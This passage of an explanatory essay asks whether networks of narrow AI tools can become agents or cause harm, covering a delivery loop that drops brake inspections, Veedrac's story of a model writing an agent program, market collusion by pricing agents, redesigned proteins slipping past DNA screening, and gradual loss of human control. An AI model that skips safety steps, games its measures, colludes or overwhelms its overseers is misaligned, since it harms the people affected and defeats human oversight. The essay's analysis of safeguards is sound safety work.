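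The hospital still has to test the assembled system, because contracts and separation cover only the connections its engineers know about. A test run that uses ten tools together covers 45 pairs of tools, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover all 780 pairs. Software engineers call this combinatorial interaction testing. The hospital could fill the record system with invented patients, give the assistant many ordinary and hostile requests, and check whether any invented name is sent outside the hospital.

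Such tests can find a missing rule, but they can't show that none is left. Two tools can run in the same test without receiving the request that makes them dangerous together. According to *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, many benchmarks still test one boundary at a time, while real failures cross several. Each new tool also adds combinations to test, and a forty-first would create 40 new pairs and 780 new triples.

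### When component checks are enough

Checking components separately is enough when no harmful result depends on more than one of them. If only a delete command can erase a patient's record, and no component has that command, no combination of components can erase one. This works for dangers with a single, well-understood cause, but engineers have to be sure that nothing else can erase a record.

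Checking one component very thoroughly can also be enough. Suppose all data leaving the hospital has to pass through one gateway, which accepts only appointment reminders with a date, a time and a room number. Even if the other tools were badly designed, or were general models with unknown goals, they couldn't send out a patient's full record. But the gateway has to work for any input, including room numbers that encode a message. It also prevents only leaks through the network, not other harms such as a wrong diagnosis.

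When a limit applies to a total quantity, engineers can divide it among the system's parts. If each of the 40 battery chargers can draw at most 7.5 megawatts, together they can never draw more than 300. The engineers then need to check only that each charger stays within its own limit. This wastes some capacity, since a charger can't use what the others leave free, but the engineers don't have to predict how the 40 systems will interact.

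Fixed groups of narrow systems can often meet one of these conditions, because they have few connections and their engineers know what passes through each. The conditions are much harder to meet for an assistant that chooses freely among 40 tools, or for a laboratory that combines narrow systems to make things nobody has made before. In those cases, even a thorough check of every component doesn't establish what the whole system can do.

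## Can a combination of tools act as an agent?

Spera's theorem is about capabilities that a combination has but its parts lack, such as leaking a record. Agency could be another such capability. If so, a company that bought only tools could end up with an agent.

### A delivery loop

Suppose a parcel company with ten vans uses simple software to plan its deliveries. Every morning, a planner uses the orders and a road map to list possible plans for the day. A simulator uses a log of earlier days to predict how many parcels each plan would deliver and what it would cost. A line of ordinary code picks the plan with the highest score, which is €5 per parcel minus running costs. A scheduler sends that plan to the drivers' phones. In the evening, the day's results go into the log, and the next morning the software starts again.

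Each driver works eight hours, 40 minutes of which go on a brake inspection. The planner treats the inspection as one more job that it can include or leave out. One morning it lists three plans:

| Plan | Brake inspections | Predicted parcels | Predicted cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: yesterday's routes | Yes | 200 | €700 | 300 |
| B: shorter routes | Yes | 212 | €720 | 340 |
| C: shorter routes | No | 230 | €740 | 410 |

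The loop runs plan C. Nobody told it to skip the inspections, but an inspection takes 40 minutes and earns nothing, so a search for the highest score drops it. If skipping inspections adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of a crash that costs €200,000, the expected cost is €200 a day, which would cut plan C's score to 210, the lowest of the three. The simulator may have predicted the parcels and running costs perfectly, but its designers never had it predict crashes.

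### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, made a formal test out of the idea that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm passes because it would set a different price if it knew its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails because, although it reduces the flow as well as any valve could, it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

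They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. If it goes right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it goes left, 30%. Suppose researchers move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to find out. A mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. It will also switch sides if the ice instead becomes so slippery that it slips more than half the time.

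To apply the test to the delivery company, suppose the company fits each van with a lock that keeps the engine off until a mechanic has signed for the brakes. Under plan C, the vans now deliver nothing. The loop may still choose plan C once, but the log then records a day without deliveries, the simulator lowers its forecast for plan C, and the loop runs plan B the next morning. The loop changed its action because the action's effects had changed, so it passes the test.

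None of the parts passes the test. The planner lists the same three plans with or without the lock. The selection code picks the highest number whatever the numbers mean, and the scheduler sends out whatever plan it receives. The simulator is a harder case because its forecasts do change. But they would change in the same way if nobody used them, so the simulator isn't choosing them for their effects. Kenton and colleagues build this check into their formal method by counting a variable as a decision only if it stops adapting once it no longer affects anything.

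The method can also identify an agent's goal. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. Similarly, if the parcel company replaced the €5 per parcel with a fixed daily sum, the loop would choose the cheapest plan, however few parcels it delivered. The loop's goal is therefore a high score, and deliveries are a means to it only as long as they raise the score.

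Five things make the loop an agent: options, predicted effects, selection, action and memory. Without the selection code or the scheduler, a manager would receive three scored plans, much as a driver receives routes from Google Maps. Without the log, the loop would keep running plan C after the company fitted the locks, at least until an engineer corrected the simulator. Predictions are the easiest of the five to do without, because a loop could try plans at random and repeat the ones that scored well, although this might take months. The loop is an agent without a self-model, so Von Wendt's rule, which forbids combining strategic self-awareness with the ability to plan and act, would allow it.

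### How much depends on where one draws the line

Whether a combination of tools is an agent depends on what counts as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater somebody has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by itself it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Similarly, a delivery loop without a log is not an agent by itself, but it becomes one again if we include the engineer who corrects the simulator.

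Kenton and colleagues also analyse a learning system that resembles the delivery loop. A critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and an actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. In a detailed diagram these are two agents, one aiming for accurate predictions and the other for high ratings from the critic. In a coarser diagram they are one agent that aims for reward. Treating only the critic as an agent is an easy mistake, and it wrongly suggests that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. By the same reasoning, if the parcel company keeps retraining its simulator to reduce errors, the simulator and its training count as an agent that aims for accuracy. An inspector who examined only that part would correctly conclude that it isn't trying to influence how many parcels arrive.

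Researchers made a similar mistake when they proposed a way to keep a content recommender from pushing people towards extreme views that make their clicks easier to predict. The recommender would aim for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually train such a model on past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations changed people's opinions. If recommendations had changed opinions differently, the model would be different, and so would the recommendations. The recommender may therefore still influence opinions in a goal-directed way, although its designers thought they had removed the incentive.

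*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test as arbitrary in a different respect. Researchers can describe the mouse's situation with or without extra variables for how the ice and the cheese behave. The method finds an agent in only one of these descriptions, although both describe essentially the same situation. The paper also favours a continuous measure over a yes-or-no answer. That seems right for the delivery loop, which chooses from three plans once a day and is much less of an agent than a system that chooses from thousands every second. But the objections are mostly about how to measure agency, and they give the company no reason to think its loop is harmless.

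### Could such loops arise by accident?

The parcel company connected its tools on purpose, even if it didn't think of the result as an agent. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a good enough tool may itself recommend being turned into an agent. If somebody asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, the tool is one of the most useful of those resources. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it, and this becomes more true as the tool gets more intelligent.

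The plan needn't be so explicit. Armstrong suggests it could be a complicated scheme that makes the tool an agent as a side effect, or one that copies its software into an agent. It could also lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. The parcel company might ask a general model how to deliver more parcels next year. A sensible answer would be to let the software send new routes to the drivers every few minutes, without waiting for a manager to approve them. This would probably work, and the model could recommend it without having goals of its own.

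One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop wouldn't create an agent, because the agent would keep going, which would violate the instruction to stop. The reply was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, but people can still turn the tool into an agent by carrying out that plan. The commenter wasn't convinced, and noted that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells.

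Google Maps supports the commenter's point mainly because it is narrow. It only compares routes, so letting Google Maps drive the car is not among its options. The company's planner can combine routes and jobs in any way without ever proposing a change to its own role. Armstrong's argument applies to tools that can consider almost any plan, including plans about themselves. Another commenter asked when it makes sense to think about how hypothetical systems might fail. Armstrong answered that he could certainly construct a toy example in which a tool's best plan is to become an agent, and that the real question was how far the example generalises.

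*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, describes a fictional tool that produces an agent without any plan to change itself. The tool is a language model that only predicts text, keeps no memory between questions, and can think for only the equivalent of about ten seconds. A developer asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it to write code for each idea, and runs all the code.

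The model didn't need a hidden aim to write this program, because it had learned to give good answers, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer. In the story, the developer reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac imagines that if it had been run, it would most likely have crashed or sent out many unwanted orders. But one of the many copies might have noticed that they were badly coordinated and started to improve the program. In this scenario, progress speeds up when one branch starts saving its results in a database, and that branch then shuts down the others.

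Like the delivery loop, the original program has options and acts on them, but it runs every idea instead of selecting among them, and it has no memory. In the story, it becomes dangerous once it gains both selection and memory. Veedrac also points out that the agent part needn't be intelligent, since a few badly written scripts are enough if they keep calling a powerful model. The code that selects a plan is also the simplest part of the delivery loop.

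A commenter accused Veedrac of presenting an intuition as an argument, and rejected the claim that being an agent is independent of being good at finding solutions. The criticism seems fair, because a loop that learns from its results will usually find better solutions than a model that answers once. But the story depends only on the weaker claim that a very good answer can contain an agent. The program in the story no longer looks far-fetched, since developers now write scaffolds that repeatedly call a model and run the code it produces. The runaway improvement is still fiction, because it requires a model that can keep improving the program and a computer that will run anything. AlphaFold couldn't start this process, because it can output only the shape of a protein.

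### Groups that act as one

Philosophers were asking whether a group can be an agent long before anyone connected AI systems. The usual example is a corporation. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups have beliefs and aims of their own, which can differ from those of their members. A voting puzzle shows how. Suppose three inspection systems judge a van, which is fit to drive only if both its brakes and its tyres are sound:

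| | Brakes sound? | Tyres sound? | Van fit to drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System 2 | Yes | No | No |
| System 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each system is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. To act sensibly, the group needs a rule for avoiding contradictions. If the rule is to vote on the brakes and tyres and infer from those votes whether the van is fit to drive, the group will judge it fit even though two of its three members disagree.

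*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes philosophers who reject group agents, holding that a collective's agency is never more than the sum of its members' agency. Much of that debate is about blame, such as whether one could hold the German people responsible for the atrocities of the Second World War. The parcel company doesn't need to settle the debate, because its loop skips the inspections whether or not it counts as a group agent. The company can find out by experiment what would make the loop stop skipping them.

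*From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies List and Pettit's idea to AI and suggests that group agents could emerge from markets in AI services as well as from deliberate design. If specialised systems are more efficient, they will have to coordinate, and a group agent may easily emerge from that coordination. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has. But coordination alone doesn't make a group an agent. Traffic lights running on a fixed timetable can coordinate very well along a road, yet they won't adapt when the traffic changes.

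### General intelligence spread across a network

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear in this way, as a patchwork, or network, of limited agents that together can do what none of them can do alone. They call this kind of AGI a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent takes an order for a financial report. It has a second agent search for news and company filings, a third extract figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth write and run code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results. In a larger network, agents would send each task to whichever other agent had the best skills or tools for it, and break up tasks that no single agent could do. Tomašev and colleagues expect companies to build such networks because the most powerful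 model is too expensive for most jobs, and cheaper specialists are often good enough.

The agents also have to find and understand one another. Tomašev and colleagues think shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, may be as important as the agents' own skills. The network stays sparse if connecting a new agent remains difficult, but if it becomes almost effortless, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards. The change could also come suddenly, when somebody introduces a better program for dividing up the work.

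People could be part of the patchwork. A network might hire a chemist to check one reaction or a courier to move a box, while setting the goals and coordinating the work itself. Tomašev and colleagues still count this as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, because the people do only narrow tasks. The van drivers are already in this position, doing physical work and making observations for a loop that determines where they go.

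A patchwork AGI might arrive without anyone noticing, since no single system would pass a test for general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that regularly solve problems in many fields that none of their members could solve alone. They would track the hardest tasks that the best groups can complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also look for groups of agents that keep exchanging a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores". If the change is gradual, there may be no clear threshold, and observers would have to follow trends.

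The hypothesis is weaker evidence against von Wendt than it may seem, because it is about combining agents, not pure tools. These agents have limited skills, but each already plans and acts. The hypothesis also relies on an outdated picture of AI. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. By late 2026, agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single models become more general, a patchwork is less likely to be the first AGI. But networks of stronger agents could do things that their members can't do alone, so people still need to monitor them.

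A network can behave badly even when each of its members behaves well. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents in a market divided up the products among themselves or reduced competition without being told to collude. Each agent pursued the goal it had been given, so testing any one of them alone would not have revealed a problem.

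### When better channels are enough

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) uses a mathematical model to suggest that a population of agents could become organised without any change in the agents. In the model, many agents meet in pairs, and each chooses either to go or to defer. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Deferring together isn't stable, because either agent could gain by going instead. If the agents can't tell who should go and each considers only its own payoff, they end up choosing at random and earn 2.5 on average.

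They can do better if each agent has a record of its past choices that others can at least roughly see. An agent that has often gone in the past goes again, and its partner defers. This adds to both records and makes the roles clearer next time. Whether the roles become stable depends on what Puelma Touzel calls the loop gain, the product of four factors: how long the records last, how well agents interpret them, how clearly agents can see them, and how firmly established the conventions are that link records to roles. Differences between agents fade if the gain is below 1, but if it is above 1, they grow until the population has split into stable roles.

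Suppose the gain is 0.9. If the company that runs the network reduces the noise in the records by a fifth, the gain rises to 1.125 and roles appear. The company could also produce roles by pairing agents with opposite records instead of at random, which can double the gain. In both cases every agent is as capable as before, so tests of individual agents would miss the change. Below a certain level of ability, however, even the best matching can't sustain roles.

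The model also predicts a warning sign. As the gain *g* approaches 1, the variance of the agents' records grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *g*). It is twice its level at zero gain when *g* is 0.5 and ten times that level when *g* is 0.9. Someone with access to the records could therefore see the change coming if the gain rises slowly enough and there are enough agents to measure. Puelma Touzel notes that the company running the network has little incentive to provide that access.

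This theory covers one simple game, and Puelma Touzel didn't test it on real AI agents. Stable roles also fall far short of general intelligence. The model is still relevant to Drexler's proposal to use AI systems that keep no memory between tasks. Such systems couldn't build up records themselves, but the model works the same way if the platform keeps the records for them. A marketplace that rates its AI services and shows the ratings to other services would already be doing this.

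### Where must a person or a limit stand?

Drexler relies on bounded tasks and human choice to prevent such loops. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he adds that doing a bounded job well means using as few resources as possible, not gathering more. That is true of each day's delivery plan, but the loop starts again every morning with a longer log and has no end date. A series of bounded tasks can therefore serve an open-ended aim. The parcel company would have to bound the loop as well, for example by having the loop's permission to send out plans expire every Friday unless a manager renews it.

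A manager has to choose the plan after the selection code runs and before the scheduler acts on it, and has to see what each plan leaves out. If the screen shows only plan C's 230 parcels and score of 410, the plan looks excellent. Another program could help by listing every job from yesterday's plan that is missing from today's. The manager also has to be willing to reject plans. A manager who always approves the plan with the highest score does just what the selection code did, so the loop is still an agent, with a person as one of its parts. This is Armstrong's case of a tool whose advice people always follow. The company could check whether this is happening by occasionally proposing a plan with an obvious fault.

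Bengio and colleagues would instead keep their Scientist AI Predictor free of goals and put any agency the system needs into ordinary code that people can inspect, with the Guardrail checking what the system does. In the delivery loop, that code is one line, €5 per parcel minus costs, and an auditor can see that it doesn't include brakes. If the company had asked a general language model to choose "the best plan", the auditor would have no such line to read. But the auditor still has to think of brakes, and the line shows only what the loop pursues, not which plans it will find. The Guardrail might catch plan C, because a broad predictor could connect missing inspections with crashes. However, their safety bound doesn't cover agents built this way.

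The company could also add a penalty to the score. Plan C beats plan B by 70 points, so any penalty above €70 for skipping the inspections would change the choice. But the penalty would solve only this problem, and the loop might next drop the drivers' breaks. A lock on the vans is more reliable because a high score can't override it. Even then, if the planner can adjust how long each job takes, the loop may cut inspections to one minute and still get them signed off. A mechanic has to decide whether the brakes are safe, and the planner must not be able to cut the mechanic's time.

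These arrangements become harder to maintain as the loop gets faster. If it makes a new plan every minute, a manager who needs five minutes to review each plan can check only one in five. If it makes one every ten seconds, the manager can check one in thirty. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same problem in networks of agents and warn that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm the people who check it. If every plan had to wait for approval, the company would lose most of the benefit of replanning so often.

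The manager can instead approve a range of plans in advance, for example by letting routes change from minute to minute while inspections and breaks stay fixed. Tomašev and colleagues also propose circuit breakers, which slow or stop the agents when activity changes abruptly. The parcel company could pause the loop whenever predicted deliveries rise by more than 10% in a day. Plan C would trigger a pause, because 230 parcels is 15% more than yesterday's 200. But if the loop had run plan B for a day first, plan C would be an increase of only 8.5% and would not trigger a pause. The company should therefore compare each plan with the last one that a person reviewed. During a pause the vans can follow that reviewed plan, but a loop that balances a power grid may have no such plan to fall back on.

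The drivers can stop the loop too. Unlike the manager, a driver has only one van to think about, and can refuse to leave until somebody has checked its brakes. The company would lose this protection if it switched to self-driving vans.

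## Can narrow systems cause a catastrophe with no agent involved?

The parcel company's tools dropped the brake inspections because together they acted as an agent. Narrow systems can also do serious damage when none of them, alone or combined, has a dangerous goal. A person can misuse a scientific tool, many simple programs can react to one another faster than anyone can follow, and people can gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back. Von Wendt conceded that narrow AI could be very dangerous even without AGI, but he didn't try to estimate how far the harm could spread.

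### Tools that can design poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals looks for new drugs with AI software that proposes molecules and gives lower scores to those it predicts to be toxic. When the organisers of an arms control conference asked the company to speak about misuse, its staff reversed that part of the scoring. Within hours the software had listed 40,000 molecules it predicted to be highly toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They included a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared even more toxic. The staff had worked on drugs for decades and wrote that the possibility of such misuse "had never previously struck us".

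Nobody made any of the molecules. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a tool, but not that the new molecules are toxic. The exercise is still a problem for von Wendt's position, because the software had no goals and no self-model, and a person needed to make only a small change for it to search for poisons.

Some dangerous toxins are proteins, and laboratories often make proteins from synthetic DNA ordered from a supplier. Many suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. Protein design tools can weaken this check because they can change much of a protein's sequence while trying to keep its function. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) redesigned 72 proteins of concern on a computer and found that thousands of the variants got past the screening software (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening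 against generative protein design tools*). They then worked with suppliers and software makers to update the software, which then caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to still work. The other 3% matter less if suppliers report suspicious orders as well as cancelling them, since anyone who kept trying would soon trigger a report.

To turn a design into a weapon, someone has to make the substance, test it, produce enough of it and deliver it. Each step takes skill and gives other people a chance to notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that nobody can tell whether an AI-generated biological design is useful until someone makes and evaluates it. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of five steps, including the design. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. A perfect design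 tool would make the design step certain and raise the overall chance to about 6%. A general system that raised the chance at every step to 70% through good advice would bring it to about 17%. On these made-up numbers, the narrow tool adds a real risk, but much less than the general system does.

The scale of the harm depends on whether the weapon can spread by itself. A US National Academies report found that AI tools could already redesign toxins, but that the threat would probably stay local (Fuller, 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*). A virus, however, can copy itself, so a single success could harm people all over the world. In March 2025 the National Academies found that no AI tool could design a completely new virus. That finding now needs qualifying, because researchers have since used AI models to help generate new genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria).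 *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes this work and reports concern that similar methods could work for small viruses with pandemic potential, though nobody has shown that they would.

The US government tightened DNA screening on 5 November 2026 with a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), verify the customer and report flagged orders. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up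 to five years.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The Congressional Research Service notes that it places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could still spread abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. But DNA screening can't stop anyone from making a nerve agent, which isn't made from DNA. The researchers behind the 2022 exercise found few if any checks on companies that make new chemicals to order.

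### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of harm from fast interaction comes from the stock market. Staff at the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US shares and futures, reconstructed it in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Share prices had been falling all day because of the European debt crisis, and there were already fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

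Each minute, the fund's program tried to sell 9% as many contracts as had been traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These traders avoid holding much for long, so they soon began to sell as well, largely to one another, and the same contracts changed hands again and again. Trading volume rose even though hardly anyone new wanted to buy, so the fund's program sold faster. For example, if 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next, and if traders then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 18,000.

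Shortly after 2:45, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The E-Mini's price had fallen by more than 5% in less than five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price stopped falling, then recovered. CME Group, which owns the exchange, later testified that shares had kept falling because the stock exchanges had no such pause. CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing fits the official account.

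By then many firms had paused the programs that normally trade individual shares. For some shares, the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, so a few sold for one cent and others for $100,000. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out about $1 trillion. Most prices had returned to normal by 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from their earlier level.

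The fund's program did what its users had asked, and it wasn't much of an agent, since it ignored how its sales affected the price. Misuse may also have played a part. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Economists still disagree about how much he and the fund each contributed.

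### What the circuit breakers did

The US markets already had circuit breakers, rules that stop all trading after a large fall, but the Dow's drop of about 9% on 6 May was short of the 10% needed to trigger the first one. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any large company's share whose price moved sharply within five minutes. The pause came only after a trade at the extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could trigger it. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, exchanges began in April 2013 to replace this pause with a rule that blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the last five minutes. If the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

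The SEC also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. A crash like the one in 2010 would therefore probably cause a halt.

These limits had their first real test when COVID-19 spread in March 2020. On four days that month, the market fell by 7% and trading stopped. On 16 March it reached the limit one second after opening. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges wrote that report with advice from trading firms, and nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. Prices still fell 12% on 16 March, because a pause can stop programs from driving one another's sales but can't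 remove a real reason to sell.

### Normal accidents

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents of this kind come from two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if each event leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that engineers can prepare for most of its failures, while a university is complex but usually has time to correct a mistake in one department. Perrow expected that in a system with both properties, small failures would occasionally combine into an accident that spreads before anyone understands it. He called such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they come from the way the system is built.

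The market in 2010 had both properties. Trading volume connected the fund's program to the high-frequency traders in a way that neither the fund nor the traders had planned for, and the worst of the fall took only minutes. The five-second pause worked because it loosened the coupling, and nobody had to understand the problem first.

Perrow also warned that safety devices can make a system more complex. On 24 August 2015, SEC staff counted 1,278 uses of a safeguard that pauses trading, across 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds were made up of other shares, so pauses in those shares made it hard for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

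The usual objection to Perrow's prediction comes from researchers who studied organisations that seem to escape it. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, looked at aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a rule that even junior staff may stop an operation. Others complain that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, so after an accident it is easy to decide that the system had too much of both. A long safe record also doesn't refute him, because he never said how soon an accident would come.

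The theory is therefore more useful for designing systems than for predicting disasters. The Berkeley researchers' findings are also less reassuring for programs that react in milliseconds, because people don't have time to see a problem and shout, as a sailor on a flight deck does. Alert people can make a group of narrow systems safer only if something slows the systems down first.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

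Fast interaction can also do harm without a crash. Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed this in a 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by simulating a market in which simple learning programs set prices for competing products. Each program learned by trial and error from recent prices and its own profits. The programs couldn't exchange messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

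With two programs, profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If each firm would make €100 under competition and €200 under a monopoly, that would mean about €185 each. With four programs, profits still ended up 56% of the way. When Calvano and colleagues forced one of two programs to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again, which made undercutting unprofitable.

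Learning took 850,000 rounds on average. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years, so the experiment doesn't show that programs would learn this in a real market. Firms could train them in a simulation first, but a rival's program might behave differently from the simulated one.

Evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, suggests that something similar can happen in practice. In a 2024 paper, Stephanie Assad and three colleagues found that stations that adopted the software earned higher margins, but only if they had competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when every station adopted it. That is hard to explain if the software just helped each station predict demand. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from how their prices moved.

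In a second case, with a different mechanism, many American landlords took advice on rents from the same company, RealPage, whose software used private data from competing landlords. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that this coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in the affected buildings. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage from using competing landlords' private data to set current rents, and would let it train its models on such data only if the data was at least a year old.

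Calvano's programs choose prices for their effect on profit, so they count as agents in the same limited sense as a chess engine. They don't model the law, the customer, or even the idea of an agreement. Courts find such cases difficult because competition law usually depends on finding an agreement between people. Customers are harmed, but they can survive the harm while regulators work out a response.

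### More capable agents can coordinate badly too

Systems with more general abilities can also have these problems, even when they can talk to one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested language-model agents in 77 scenarios, and they often did badly. In one environment, between four and sixteen researchers shared a budget too small for all their computing jobs. When a single agent based on Anthropic's Opus 5 served all of them, it achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent, the agents achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they could not.

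In another environment, agents placed group orders for food or travel. One user asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent this request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message had reached its working context. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these cases succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without the check. Putting one agent in charge of placing the order hardly helped. The check worked much like the pause in E-Mini trading, since it kept one system from acting before information from the others could reach it.

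The study is about agents, so it can't show how narrow tools would behave. Some of the failures depend on abilities that most narrow tools lack. For example, agents made unfounded claims about people in more than half of the group-order runs with Anthropic's two models. The losses were also small, such as a wrong lunch order. The shared budget is closer to a problem that narrow systems have, as when 40 battery chargers overload one supply line.

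### Losing control slowly

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described a much slower danger in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. It opens with a scenario in which AI makes people much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, while goals that are hard to measure fall behind. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, half of them reported, and the police use software to choose the programme that will reduce reports the most. Better street patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and cut reports from 500 to 450. A longer reporting form would prevent none, but if it lowered the share reported to 40%, reports would fall to 400, so the software would choose the form.

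People would notice a mistake this crude and correct the measure. Christiano expects such corrections to work for some time. But each correction adds another measure for the software to optimise, and it becomes harder for people to notice when the software satisfies the measures without doing what they intended. Companies would report real profits and governments would report falling crime, while people had less and less influence over what was happening. There might never be an obvious moment to stop, because most of the numbers would look good.

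Jan Kulveit and five co-authors reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do more of this work, these institutions have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system does what its owner wants. They compare this to countries where the government gets most of its money from oil, so it depends less on its citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore them. The changes could also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their money to influence the law in ways that make it easier to replace more workers.

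Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected on LessWrong that this is implausible if developers can make each AI system follow its user's intentions at little extra cost. People could then ask their own systems how to protect their interests, and act on the advice before it was too late. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power. His objection is strong for people who still have property or votes to bargain with, but weaker for people who have already lost most of their influence, because good advice doesn't give them bargaining power.

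Neither scenario depends on a single general system. Christiano's early stages need only software that can improve a number, and ranking systems for news and video already do that. His later stages are harder to reach with narrow systems, because the software has to find ways around repeated corrections in many areas of life. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on how much human work AI replaces. A separate narrow system for each job could in principle replace as many people as one general system. But as Aguirre's example of driving suggests, many ordinary jobs need broad knowledge, so narrow systems would probably leave more work to people. Von Wendt's experts would also keep their bargaining power as long as the tools couldn't work without them.

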